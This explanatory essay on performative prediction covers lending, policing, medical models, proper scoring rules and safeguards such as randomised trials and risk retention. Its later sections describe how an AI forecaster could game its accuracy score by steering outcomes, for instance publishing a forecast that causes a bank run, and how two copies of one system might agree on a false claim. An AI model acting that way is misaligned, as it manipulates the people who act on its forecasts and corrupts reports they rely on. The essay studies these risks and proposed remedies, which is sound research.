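The basic theory also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of which models were used before it. Mortgage lending doesn't fit this assumption. A default model that lenders used in 2002 would have produced different data in 2006, because the lending in between had raised house prices. Researchers have since studied versions of the theory in which the data also depend on earlier models.

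### Applicants who adapt to the model

Borrowers who overstated their income were responding to how lenders made decisions. Machine learning researchers study this behaviour as strategic classification. An institution chooses a model that classifies people, for example as good or bad credit risks, and people then change their recorded characteristics to get a better result. The institution does best if it accounts for these changes when choosing the model. Economists call this choice a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a performatively optimal model.

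Models of strategic classification usually specify what people want and how hard it is for them to change. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes only that small changes in the predictive model lead to small changes in behaviour. This makes it more general but less informative about why people respond.

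Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two problems for a bank that predicts default. If high interest rates cause some of the defaults, the bank may solve the problem by including the interest rate in its model. The second problem is harder to deal with. It arises when customers change their payment patterns or other characteristics because of the model, since the old relationship between those characteristics and default may disappear.

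Perdomo and colleagues simulated the second problem with credit records for 18,357 people, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. They assumed that applicants could change three of the ten recorded characteristics: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. An applicant with characteristics $x$ changed them to

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta,$$

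where $\theta$ now stands for the model's coefficients on those three characteristics. People therefore made the biggest changes to whatever counted most in the model. These changes improved how an applicant looked but had no effect on whether they defaulted.

The model settled within a few rounds of retraining when $\varepsilon$ was small, but never settled when it was large. In a simpler version with two characteristics, the stable model was close to the optimal one for a small $\varepsilon$, but the model swung back and forth for a large one.

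The theorem's guarantee covers very little of this range. With the values in the simulation, $\gamma/\beta$ is at most about 0.03, so for a coefficient of 1 the guarantee applies only if applicants shift a characteristic by less than 0.03 standard deviations. When Perdomo and colleagues adjusted the model a little in each round instead of refitting it completely, it converged in some cases, although no case met the corresponding condition. The conditions are therefore sufficient but often stricter than necessary. The original credit records were real, but Perdomo and colleagues chose how applicants would react, so the simulation can't show how strongly real borrowers respond.

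Retraining a model on mortgages with unchecked income could lead to a similar cycle. As more borrowers exaggerate, stated income predicts default less well, and a retrained model gives it less weight. Borrowers then gain less by lying. If enough of them stop, stated income predicts default better, the next model gives it more weight, and borrowers again have more reason to lie. The process might settle at a point where stated income has a little weight and some people exaggerate, but a lender that asked for payslips could make better use of income data.

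### Calibrated forecasts that are of no use

The 1954 papers showed that a correct forecast can exist, but they gave no practical way to find it. Perdomo has since shown that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, no matter how abruptly people react. The forecaster makes a prediction, observes the outcome and adjusts the next prediction to correct for the errors so far. Afterwards, the forecaster chooses at random among all the prediction rules used along the way. Quadrupling the number of observed outcomes roughly halves the remaining error.

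These forecasts can be multicalibrated, which means they match outcomes within many groups of people as well as overall. Choosing the forecast at random helps when a small change in the forecast makes the true probability jump. Suppose the true probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50 percent, and one point below it for higher forecasts. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who announces 50 percent half the time and very slightly more the other half is right on average.

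This forecaster is about as uninformative as possible, because the event happens about half the time and nobody can tell when. A forecast of 0 percent would have made the probability 1 percent, and a forecast of 100 percent would have made it 99 percent. Either forecast would have been wrong by one percentage point, but the average squared error would have been 0.01 instead of about 0.25. In this example, a calibrated forecaster has the highest possible performative risk.

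If the event is a default, the forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are equally accurate, but one leads to almost no defaults and the other to almost nothing else. (The incentives of a forecaster who can choose between such outcomes are a separate problem.)

Perdomo's method also assumes that forecasts change only what happens to people, so it doesn't cover applicants who change their characteristics or new applicants who apply because approval has become easy. It would be slow for mortgages too, because the forecaster needs to see how loans turn out, and during a boom that could take until house prices fall.

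### Predictive policing

Retraining can also make a mistake look more and more certain. The best-known example is software that predicts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. Officers find some crimes only because they are present, and these crimes enter the data for the next forecast.

In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm behind the commercial system PredPol to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The records were concentrated in a few poorer, largely non-white areas, while estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. The algorithm would have sent police mainly to areas they already patrolled heavily, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac simulated the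 effect of the extra patrols by adding 20 percent to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers, its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on those places.

Danielle Ensign and colleagues explained the mechanism mathematically in 2018. In a simplified version, a city sends 100 patrols a day to two districts, in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far. Officers find a crime on 10 percent of patrols in either district. If past records show 60 crimes in the first district and 40 in the second, 60 patrols find 6 crimes in the first and 40 patrols find 4 in the second. The ratio of recorded crimes stays at 60 to 40 forever, although the districts are equally dangerous, and each day's data seem to confirm the split.

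If the districts' crime rates really do differ, the difference in patrols grows much larger than the difference in crime. If officers find crimes on 12 percent of patrols in the first district and 10 percent in the second, the first district's share of patrols slowly approaches 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues showed that the police can prevent this by giving less weight to crimes discovered in places they were more likely to visit. They also found that including crimes reported by residents weakens the feedback but doesn't remove it.

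How much patrols affect recorded crime depends heavily on the type of crime. A burglary victim usually calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, but police record drug offences mainly when they look for them. PredPol said that it did not use drug arrests, so the Oakland simulation may not describe how its product worked. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out. Recorded crime would then fall in the places with the most patrols, and a retrained model would send officers elsewhere.

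A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed the algorithm's forecasts and days when they followed forecasts by crime analysts. Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol. The trial is reasonable evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal than the analysts' forecasts did. It can't rule out feedback that affected both, since the analysts also worked from police records.

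Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company later changed its name to Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. That year the news organisation The Markup examined 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime later reported to the police. The city's police department said it had rarely used the forecasts. In Plainfield, at least, the software was too inaccurate and too rarely used for a runaway loop to have been the main problem.

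### Accurate medical models that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast can become more accurate because doctors harmed patients by acting on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of models that estimate a patient's risk of dying. If a high estimate leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the forecast appears correct.

Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed this problem in a 2025 paper in the journal *Patterns*, using radiotherapy for advanced cancer as one example. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours may also respond better to radiotherapy. If so, doctors who spare these patients a demanding treatment because they have less time to live would be withholding it from the people it helps most.

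Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones, and that all of them used to receive radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Deaths within six months when all are treated | Deaths when doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Slow-growing | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The model predicts a 50 percent risk for the first group and 30 percent for the second. Hospitals often judge such models by discrimination, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, counting ties as half. Here discrimination rises from 60 to 75 percent after doctors start using the model, although 30 more patients die.

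A calibration check would reveal a problem, because 80 percent of the first group die instead of the predicted 50. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the new model predicts 80 percent, which is correct as long as doctors keep withholding treatment. The new forecast is stable and well calibrated, and it discriminates better than the old one, but it makes radiotherapy look even less worthwhile for these patients.

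Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use hasn't changed the outcomes it predicts. If half the patients with a predicted risk of 50 percent died before and half still die, any change in their treatment made no difference on average. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion seems too strong if the model lets doctors spare patients an unpleasant treatment that wasn't helping them. Their results are mathematical and don't show how many of the models hospitals use are harmful.

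A model that helps patients can look worse for the same reason. Suppose that 30 percent of high-risk patients return to hospital within a month of leaving, but only 10 percent do if a nurse visits them at home. The hospital sends a nurse whenever the predicted risk is above 20 percent. The first model predicts 30 percent, so the nurse visits and only 10 percent return. A model retrained on these patients predicts 10 percent, so the hospital stops the visits. Then 30 percent return, and the next model predicts 30 percent again. The hospital would be better off keeping the first model, even though its forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points.

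### When forecasts change very little

These problems depend on people acting on the forecast in a way that changes the outcome, and sometimes they hardly do. Wisconsin's public schools use an early warning system that estimates how likely each student is to graduate, so that staff can help those at risk of dropping out. In 2023 Perdomo and three colleagues evaluated it with nearly a decade of data. They compared students just on either side of the cutoff for a high-risk label, much as the studies of the 620 credit score compared people on either side of that score.

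The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. The label may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Perdomo and his colleagues also argued that schools could direct help just as efficiently based on which schools and districts students attended, without individual scores.

With an effect this small, retraining the model on later students should cause few problems. But the schools introduced the system to change which students graduated, and a more successful program would have made the original forecasts less accurate. The comparison also measures only the label's effect on students near the cutoff, so it could miss an effect on students with much higher risks, or one that reached everybody in a school.

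It is often hard to predict how strongly people will react. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, notes that practitioners have no simple way to judge how severe the effect is in a given case. The Wisconsin researchers could estimate the effect because the schools used a fixed cutoff and kept years of records.

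## Forecasters rewarded for accuracy when the forecast changes the result

Forecasters paid for accuracy can earn that pay by predicting events well. If their forecasts influence events, they can also earn it by bringing about events that are easy to predict.

### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward by comparing the forecast with what happened. One common rule uses squared error. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of $p$, the error is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, and a lower error earns more. For a forecaster who believes the true probability is $q$, the expected error is

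$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, and the second doesn't depend on the report. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting $q$ honestly. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. Developers also use this rule to train large language models.

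The guarantee assumes that $q$ stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring. If the report affects the event, the forecaster can also reduce the second term, $q(1-q)$. This term is largest, at 0.25, when the event is as likely as not, and shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

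Suppose depositors closely follow one forecaster's published probability of a run on their bank. If the forecast is 10 percent, they remain calm and the chance of a run stays at 10 percent. If the forecast is 95 percent, enough of them withdraw their money to raise the chance to 95 percent.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
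| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are fixed points, so both are honest. But the second has only slightly more than half the expected error of the first, so a forecaster that optimizes only for its score will publish the second and cause the run.

The forecaster is trying to minimize expected error, not to harm the bank. If a forecast of 3 percent would reassure depositors enough to make the chance 3 percent, the expected error would be 0.029, and the forecaster would publish that forecast instead.

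Oesterheld and colleagues give their own example of a bank run, in which forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run are all correct once depositors have reacted. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Under their formula, a forecast of 100 percent makes the chance of a run 94.6 percent and has a lower expected squared error, 0.054. A forecaster scored this way can therefore gain by exaggerating as well as by choosing a more predictable result.

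### How far the best report can lie from a correct one

A forecaster may have a reason to misreport even when only one forecast is correct and people react weakly. In the earlier example, a bank offered better terms when it forecast more repayment. The forecast with the lowest expected error was nearly 7 points above the resulting repayment rate and about 8 points above the only correct forecast.

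Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how large these gaps can become. Let $\alpha$ be the most that the event's probability can move for each point of change in the forecast, which was 0.2 in that example. If $p$ is the best report under squared error, $q$ the probability it produces and $p^*$ the fixed point, then for an event that either happens or doesn't,

$$|p - q| \leq \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad |p - p^*| \leq \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}.$$

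The second limit requires $\alpha$ to be below 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the report can be up to 10 percentage points from the truth and 12.5 points from the fixed point. When the probability changes linearly with the forecast, the report can reach these limits for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5. For example, with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and 12.5 percent as the only correct forecast, the best report is 0, and the event then happens 10 percent of the time.

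They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, the best report is almost never exactly a fixed point. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the five reported probabilities and the five resulting ones was 0.10. We can't infer from such cases how strongly a real public would react.

A better scoring rule can only partly solve the problem. For events with two outcomes, some rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer likes, but they make accuracy far more valuable at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for a good forecast near two thirds and a few cents for one near one half. Such a rule also still favors either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so it doesn't remove the forecaster's reason to cause a bank run. With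 three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) added audits to a model with two outcomes and found a simple class of scoring rules that doesn't reward manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the model covers only particular forms of influence.

### When an AI system might behave this way

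Developers often train forecasting systems on questions whose answers they already know. No forecast made today can change whether a bank failed in 2023, so this training doesn't reward a system for influencing outcomes. Ordinary retraining on new data doesn't either, because it only fits the next forecast to outcomes that have already occurred. But when there are several fixed points, the one that retraining reaches depends on where it starts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, retraining that starts at 50 percent moves down to 10 percent, while retraining that starts at 70 percent moves up to 90 percent. The system may still end up with a forecast that accompanies a bank run, but not because that forecast scores better.

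Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, replies that a system could come to influence outcomes in other ways. A finished system might search over possible outputs, estimate the score of each and publish the one with the highest estimate. If its estimates include how publishing a forecast changes the result, it will choose 95 percent in the bank example.

A system trained on past data can also behave differently in use. On old questions, a system that reports its best estimate makes the same forecasts as one that gives whichever answer will score highest, so training can't distinguish between them. Their forecasts diverge only when people start to act on them. Training on the past therefore doesn't rule out score-seeking, but this doesn't show that a system is likely to learn it.

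Selection among systems will also tend to favor those that make events more predictable, if developers keep the versions that score best on live questions or customers move to the most accurate supplier. Hudson adds that future developers may build powerful systems by methods other than today's gradual adjustment of parameters, so the reassurance about ordinary training might not apply.

The evidence that models learn to steer outcomes comes from a toy experiment. Hudson trained small networks to predict the result of each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker used the predictions to choose one. The training rewarded a network for changing the choice as well as for predicting its result. The networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving.

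Hudson deliberately built this reward into the training, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training on past data has the same effect. Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports directly, without training a model. In theory, the AI forecasters that people now use could behave this way, but neither study showed them doing so.

### How well AI forecasters perform and who acts on them

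On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, although the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily explain the 0.26-point lead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

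Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI models had probably caught up with them on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but old scores are a weak guide to how people would do on today's questions.

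Hedge funds have been the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Some customers of one startup, Mantic, use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation and has worked for the British government. Another startup, FutureSearch, bets on its own system's forecasts, with a portfolio that began at \$100,000.

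Tournament results provide little evidence about what happens when forecasts influence events. Entrants in the Metaculus Cup forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil. A tournament entry can hardly change that price, but a forecast that many funds trade on might.

### A separate forecast for each action

In the earlier Covid-19 example, every forecast of infections led to a policy decision that made it wrong, because policy makers imposed social distancing only when the forecast was high. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* avoids this by using two forecasts, one for each policy. The probability of many infections is 100 percent without distancing and 0 percent with it. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the policy makers decide.

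This works if the forecast affects infections only through the policy makers' decision. If people voluntarily stay at home after reading that infections are certain without distancing, the forecast has also affected infections through their behavior and may be wrong again.

A conditional forecast can also mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election in which voters choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A bad economy could then follow the Democratic win even if the party did nothing to cause it. A forecaster can reduce this problem by adding conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. However, in a test in about late 2025, AI systems did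 significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even if the conditional forecasts are well defined, a proper scoring rule may not make forecasters report honestly. Suppose that treatment A cures a patient with probability 50 percent and treatment B with probability 25 percent, and the hospital uses whichever treatment has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the hospital uses A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a probability of only 20 percent, the hospital uses B, and the expected squared error on the correct forecast for B is 0.1875. The false forecast for A is never scored because nobody receives A.

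The 2025 paper proves that no ordinary scoring rule of practical interest can prevent misreporting for every way a decision maker might respond to forecasts. It offers two ways around this result, each with its own requirements.

The hospital could pay the forecaster according to whether the patient recovers, plus a small bonus for accuracy. If a cure earns one point, A is worth 0.25 points more than B on average, so a forecaster whose bonus is at most 0.2 points can't gain by steering the hospital towards B. To set the bonus, the hospital must know the smallest possible gap between the treatments' cure rates. It must also put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for an economic policy than for a cure.

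Alternatively, the hospital could charge the forecaster only for $(p-q)^2$ and leave out the part of the error due to the event's unpredictability. It doesn't know $q$, but it can estimate the charge from $n$ patients who received the same treatment under the same forecast. If a share $\hat{p}$ of them recover, the estimate is

$$(\hat{p}-p)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n-1}.$$

For a forecast of 30 percent and 36 recoveries among 100 patients, this gives $0.0036 - 0.0023 = 0.0013$. The subtraction removes the error due to chance variation in the sample. But the method needs at least two outcomes for each action, and a government can't repeat an epidemic under the same forecast. In the bank example, forecasts of 10 and 95 percent would both have an expected charge of zero, so the forecaster would no longer have a reason to cause the run but would also have no reason to avoid it.

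### Decision markets and random choices

In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen under each action. The decision maker uses the prices to choose an action, then cancels the bets on the others. Canceling these bets creates the same problem the hospital has with a single forecaster, because a trader who pushes down the price of A can't lose money on that bet if the hospital chooses B.

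Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that a decision maker can fix the incentives by choosing partly at random. Suppose the hospital uses the treatment with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other treatment 5 percent. It divides the forecaster's error by the probability of the treatment it used, so an error on the less likely treatment is multiplied by 20. The expected charge is then the error for A plus the error for B, whichever treatment the hospital prefers. Claiming that A cures 20 percent raises the expected error for A from 0.25 to 0.34, with no compensating gain.

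The drawback is that some patients get the worse treatment. The hospital can give it less often, but if it does so only 1 percent of the time, it has to multiply the error by 100, so the forecaster faces a small chance of a very large penalty. An AI system would need a lot of training data to learn from such rare cases. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, or don't know the exact probability that they would take it. A regulator deciding whether to rescue a bank would sometimes have to let it fail because of a random draw.

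### Competition between forecasters

Hudson's own remedy, which doesn't need random decisions, is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one for being more accurate than the others. When an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's accuracy improves by the same amount, so nobody gains from steering the decision.

Suppose two forecasters both predict that treatment A will cure 20 percent of patients and treatment B 25 percent. The forecast for B is correct, but A would actually cure 50 percent. The hospital uses B, so the forecasters have equal errors and both score zero. One of them can do better by reporting the true figure for A, if the hospital acts on the more favorable forecast for each treatment and therefore switches to A. The honest forecaster then has an expected error of 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the other, and leads by 0.09.

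Hudson proves that when all the forecasters know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and the forecasters give honest forecasts for it. If the scoring rule doesn't favor particular outcomes, only this kind of competition can guarantee that result. Forecasts for the actions not taken may still be somewhat inaccurate.

In the toy experiment, networks trained to compete did not learn to steer the decision. Competition also removed steering from networks that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts differed, competition removed it faster than training that only stopped rewarding influence.

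The proof's main weakness is its assumption that every forecaster knows the truth. Real forecasters have different information, and Hudson leaves this problem for future work. The incentive to be honest also depends on each forecaster trying to outscore the others. Two forecasters who make the same false claim both score zero, as they would if both were honest, so two copies of one AI system might have little reason to prefer honesty.

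The actions must also be described in enough detail. If the forecasters condition only on "social distancing", they may still influence how strict the rules are. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list of detailed options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,024 options need only 10 comparisons. The theorem assumes that a single decision maker uses the forecasts to choose, but in a bank run thousands of depositors act separately.

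### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to reward it only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone, waits for the result and scores the oracle automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle receives no reward. If $E$ is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

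$$R = E \times S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, $o$ is the answer and $F$ is the quantity in question. The oracle can't raise its reward by influencing readers, because in every case that counts there are none. Its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the forecast.

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 percent of its original value plus 60 percent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the oracle learns to predict 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication, but training doesn't reward the oracle for giving it. In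 the experiment, the error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but the error on published ones did not.

This inaccuracy can be an advantage when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. For example, an oracle might predict how many infections would occur if nobody read its answer. A high number gives policy makers a reason to act, even though their action makes the number wrong. The same paper suggests a version in which the hidden answers occur only inside the system's planning model, so people can read every real answer.

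Armstrong and O'Rourke's design works only for questions that an automatic system can check while the oracle's answer stays hidden. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone must still test the treatment when the answer is hidden. People also cannot respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

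## Ways to keep a forecast safe to act on

A lender can ask for separate forecasts of defaults with and without a check, but the forecast without it is guesswork until somebody has made loans without the check. Retraining the model adds evidence from such loans only after the lender has changed its rule for everyone. Some safeguards produce that evidence earlier and on a smaller scale, while others limit the damage when a forecast fails.

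### Lending to a random sample of refused applicants

A lender can find out how refused applicants would have performed by approving a few of them by lottery. In the earlier example, the officer turned away 180 of 1,000 applicants, and the records put the default rate for the whole thousand anywhere from 2.1 to 20.1 percent. Suppose the lender lends to 40 of the 180, chosen at random, and 10 default. Each of the 40 represents 4.5 refused applicants, so the estimate for the whole group is

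$$\frac{21 + 4.5 \times 10}{1000} = 6.6\%.$$

Forty loans is a small sample, but it narrows the range to roughly 4 to 9 percent. If officers picked the 40 themselves, they would probably choose the most promising applicants, and the estimate would be too low.

The economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran an experiment of this kind with a South African consumer lender, which reconsidered a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. They found some evidence that the extra loans were profitable, so the lender had probably been too strict. The loans were small and short-term, so the results came quickly. Mortgage defaults take years to appear. The ten borrowers who default in the example would also cost the lender money, and they may lose their homes and savings.

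### Testing a check before dropping it

When a model gives a check no weight, the safe course is to keep the check until a trial has shown what happens without it. In the example, if a call to an employer costs \$50, calls for 1,000 applicants cost \$50,000 and prevent 45 defaults, so they save money if a default costs more than about \$1,100. A trial can also identify checks that are worthless, as Freddie Mac's second review by human underwriters seems to have been.

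In the trial, the lender assigns applicants at random to two groups and makes the calls for only one. The example's default rates are $p_1 = 2.6\%$ with the calls and $p_2 = 6.6\%$ without them. Suppose the lender accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise this large. The number of loans it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0870}{0.0016} \approx 427,$$

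or about 430. The group with calls needs about 525 applicants, because the officer turns away 18 percent of them. In the other group, the lender makes about 77 loans that she would have refused, and about 19 of those borrowers default. Dropping the calls for 10,000 applicants without a trial would add 450 defaults.

The trial has to be much larger if the lender wants a quick answer or runs it while house prices are rising.

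| Situation | Default rate with calls | Default rate without calls | Loans needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans have had time to go bad | 2.6% | 6.6% | 430 |
| Only a third of the defaults have happened | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1,330 |
| Troubled borrowers can sell or refinance | 1.0% | 1.5% | 7,750 |

In the last case, a trial with 430 loans in each group would detect the difference only about one time in ten. If the trial found no difference and the lender took that as proof that the calls were useless, it would repeat the original mistake.

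### New applicants and house prices

Even a perfect trial of this design would measure a default rate of 6.6 percent without calls, because it includes only people who were applying anyway. The further rise to 10.1 percent in the example comes from people who apply once they hear that approval is easy, and they wouldn't hear about a policy that a lender quietly applies to a few hundred files.

The lender can get closer by randomly choosing towns instead of applicants and advertising the new loan openly in half of them. This requires more loans, because borrowers in one town share employers and house prices, so they tend to default together. If each town supplies $m$ loans and the correlation between borrowers in a town is $\rho$, the required number of loans is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 100 loans a town and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the lender needs about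 13 towns in each group.

A trial across towns still misses the effect of lending on house prices if only one lender takes part. A small lender hardly moves prices, so borrowers in both groups sell their houses into the same market. Prices would respond only if most lenders in the chosen towns loosened their standards together, which a regulator, unlike a single lender, could arrange.

The 2004 exemption of national banks from state lending laws was accidentally close to such a trial. The extra lending lowered delinquency at first, so a regulator who judged the results after two years would have extended the experiment nationwide before the losses appeared.

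### Loosening in stages

Loosening standards in stages limits how many loans a lender makes under the new standards before it discovers a mistake. The lender might drop a check for 5 percent of applicants, wait two years to see how those loans perform, then drop it for 20 percent. The main drawback is the delay, during which competitors may take its customers.

Loosening standards in stages is not enough, because rising house prices can make each stage look safe, as they did when lenders loosened gradually between 2001 and 2006. At every stage, the lender has to keep some comparable applicants under the old rule, so that it can separate the effect of its own change from the effect of a good year. It also has to wait long enough for loans to go bad, and a stage in which prices only rose provides little evidence about what happens when they fall.

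### Watching each vintage against a preset limit

Monitoring can help a lender notice a bad decision sooner, though it can't prevent one. Suppose a lender expects 1.5 percent of each year's loans to default within 12 months, the average for subprime loans from 2000 to 2004. It expects 15 defaults among 1,000 loans, with a standard deviation of about 4, and decides in advance to tighten its rules if it sees more than 23. If the true rate is still 1.5 percent, it will see more than 23 defaults about one time in fifty. If the rate has doubled to 3 percent, it will see more than 23 nearly nine times in ten.

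By then the lender has made another year's loans. It can shorten the delay by tracking monthly batches, although smaller batches give noisier figures.

Rising house prices can also keep defaults below the limit while the loans get worse, as they did during the boom, so the limit should apply to a default rate adjusted for prices. The mix of loans also affects the rate. In RiskSpan's *Monitoring Non-QM Mortgage Delinquencies in a Shifting Market*, 5.25 percent of one group of loans from 2023 were at least 60 days behind, compared with 2.04 percent of those from 2021, even though the 2021 loans had had two more years to fail. RiskSpan, which sells loan analysis, attributes the difference largely to the higher share of fully documented loans in 2021.

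Setting the limit beforehand matters because a lender with a growing business can nearly always find a reason to wait.

### Making the lender keep part of the loss

Risk retention addresses the lender's temptation to sell a loan that it knows to be bad. In the earlier theory, a lender that sells a share $\alpha$ of its loans makes a known bad loan whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $L/(L+G)$, where $L$ is its loss from keeping the loan and $G$ its profit from selling it. If it must keep a share $r$ of every loan it sells, the condition becomes

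$$\alpha(1-r) > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

With the earlier figures, the threshold is 75 percent and the lender sells 85 percent of its loans. If it keeps 5 percent of each loan it sells, the share sold falls only to about 81 percent, so it still makes the loan. It would have to keep nearly 12 percent before refusing the loan became more profitable. Retention is expensive because it ties up money that lenders could otherwise lend again.

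The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, generally requires a firm that securitises loans to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. Loans that meet a federal definition of a safer mortgage are exempt. According to the law firm Venable (2019), the capital that lenders must hold against other loans is one of the costs of making them. The 5 percent rule applies to the firm that assembles the securities, so a broker who exaggerated a borrower's income may lose nothing if the borrower defaults.

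Retention also doesn't help when the lender believes a bad forecast, as managers may have at the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied.

### The American duty to verify income

Dodd-Frank also addressed the source of the problem. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *2013 Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Assessment Report*, it requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement, based on verified and documented information, that the borrower can repay. The rule took effect on January 10, 2014, though the Federal Reserve had applied a similar one to high-priced loans, mostly subprime, since 2009.

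A lender can comply with the ability-to-repay rule by verifying eight factors, including income, employment and other debts. It gets stronger legal protection if it makes a "qualified mortgage", which also requires verification and can't have features such as interest-only payments. The original definition also capped the debt-to-income ratio at 43 percent, with a temporary exemption for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy. The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) replaced the cap with a test based on the loan's price.

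A borrower can sue over a violation within three years, or raise it at any time as a defence against foreclosure. The CFPB estimated average damages of almost \$30,000 in a lawsuit and more than \$50,000 in a foreclosure. Investors who buy the loan are liable too, so they have a reason to care whether someone checked the borrower's income.

The duty covers only what a lender can find out when it makes the loan. According to a CFPB statement in the Federal Register (2026), a later change in the borrower's circumstances does not count against the lender if the lender could not reasonably have anticipated it. Verification therefore does nothing about a general fall in house prices, except to the extent that it slows the lending that pushed prices up.

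DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, measured the effect of the 43 percent cap. They studied jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy and so did not qualify for the exemption. They compared loans above and below the cap before and after 2014, using smaller loans as a further control.

| Outcome for jumbo loans above the cap | Estimated effect |
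|---|---|
| Interest rate | Up 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points |
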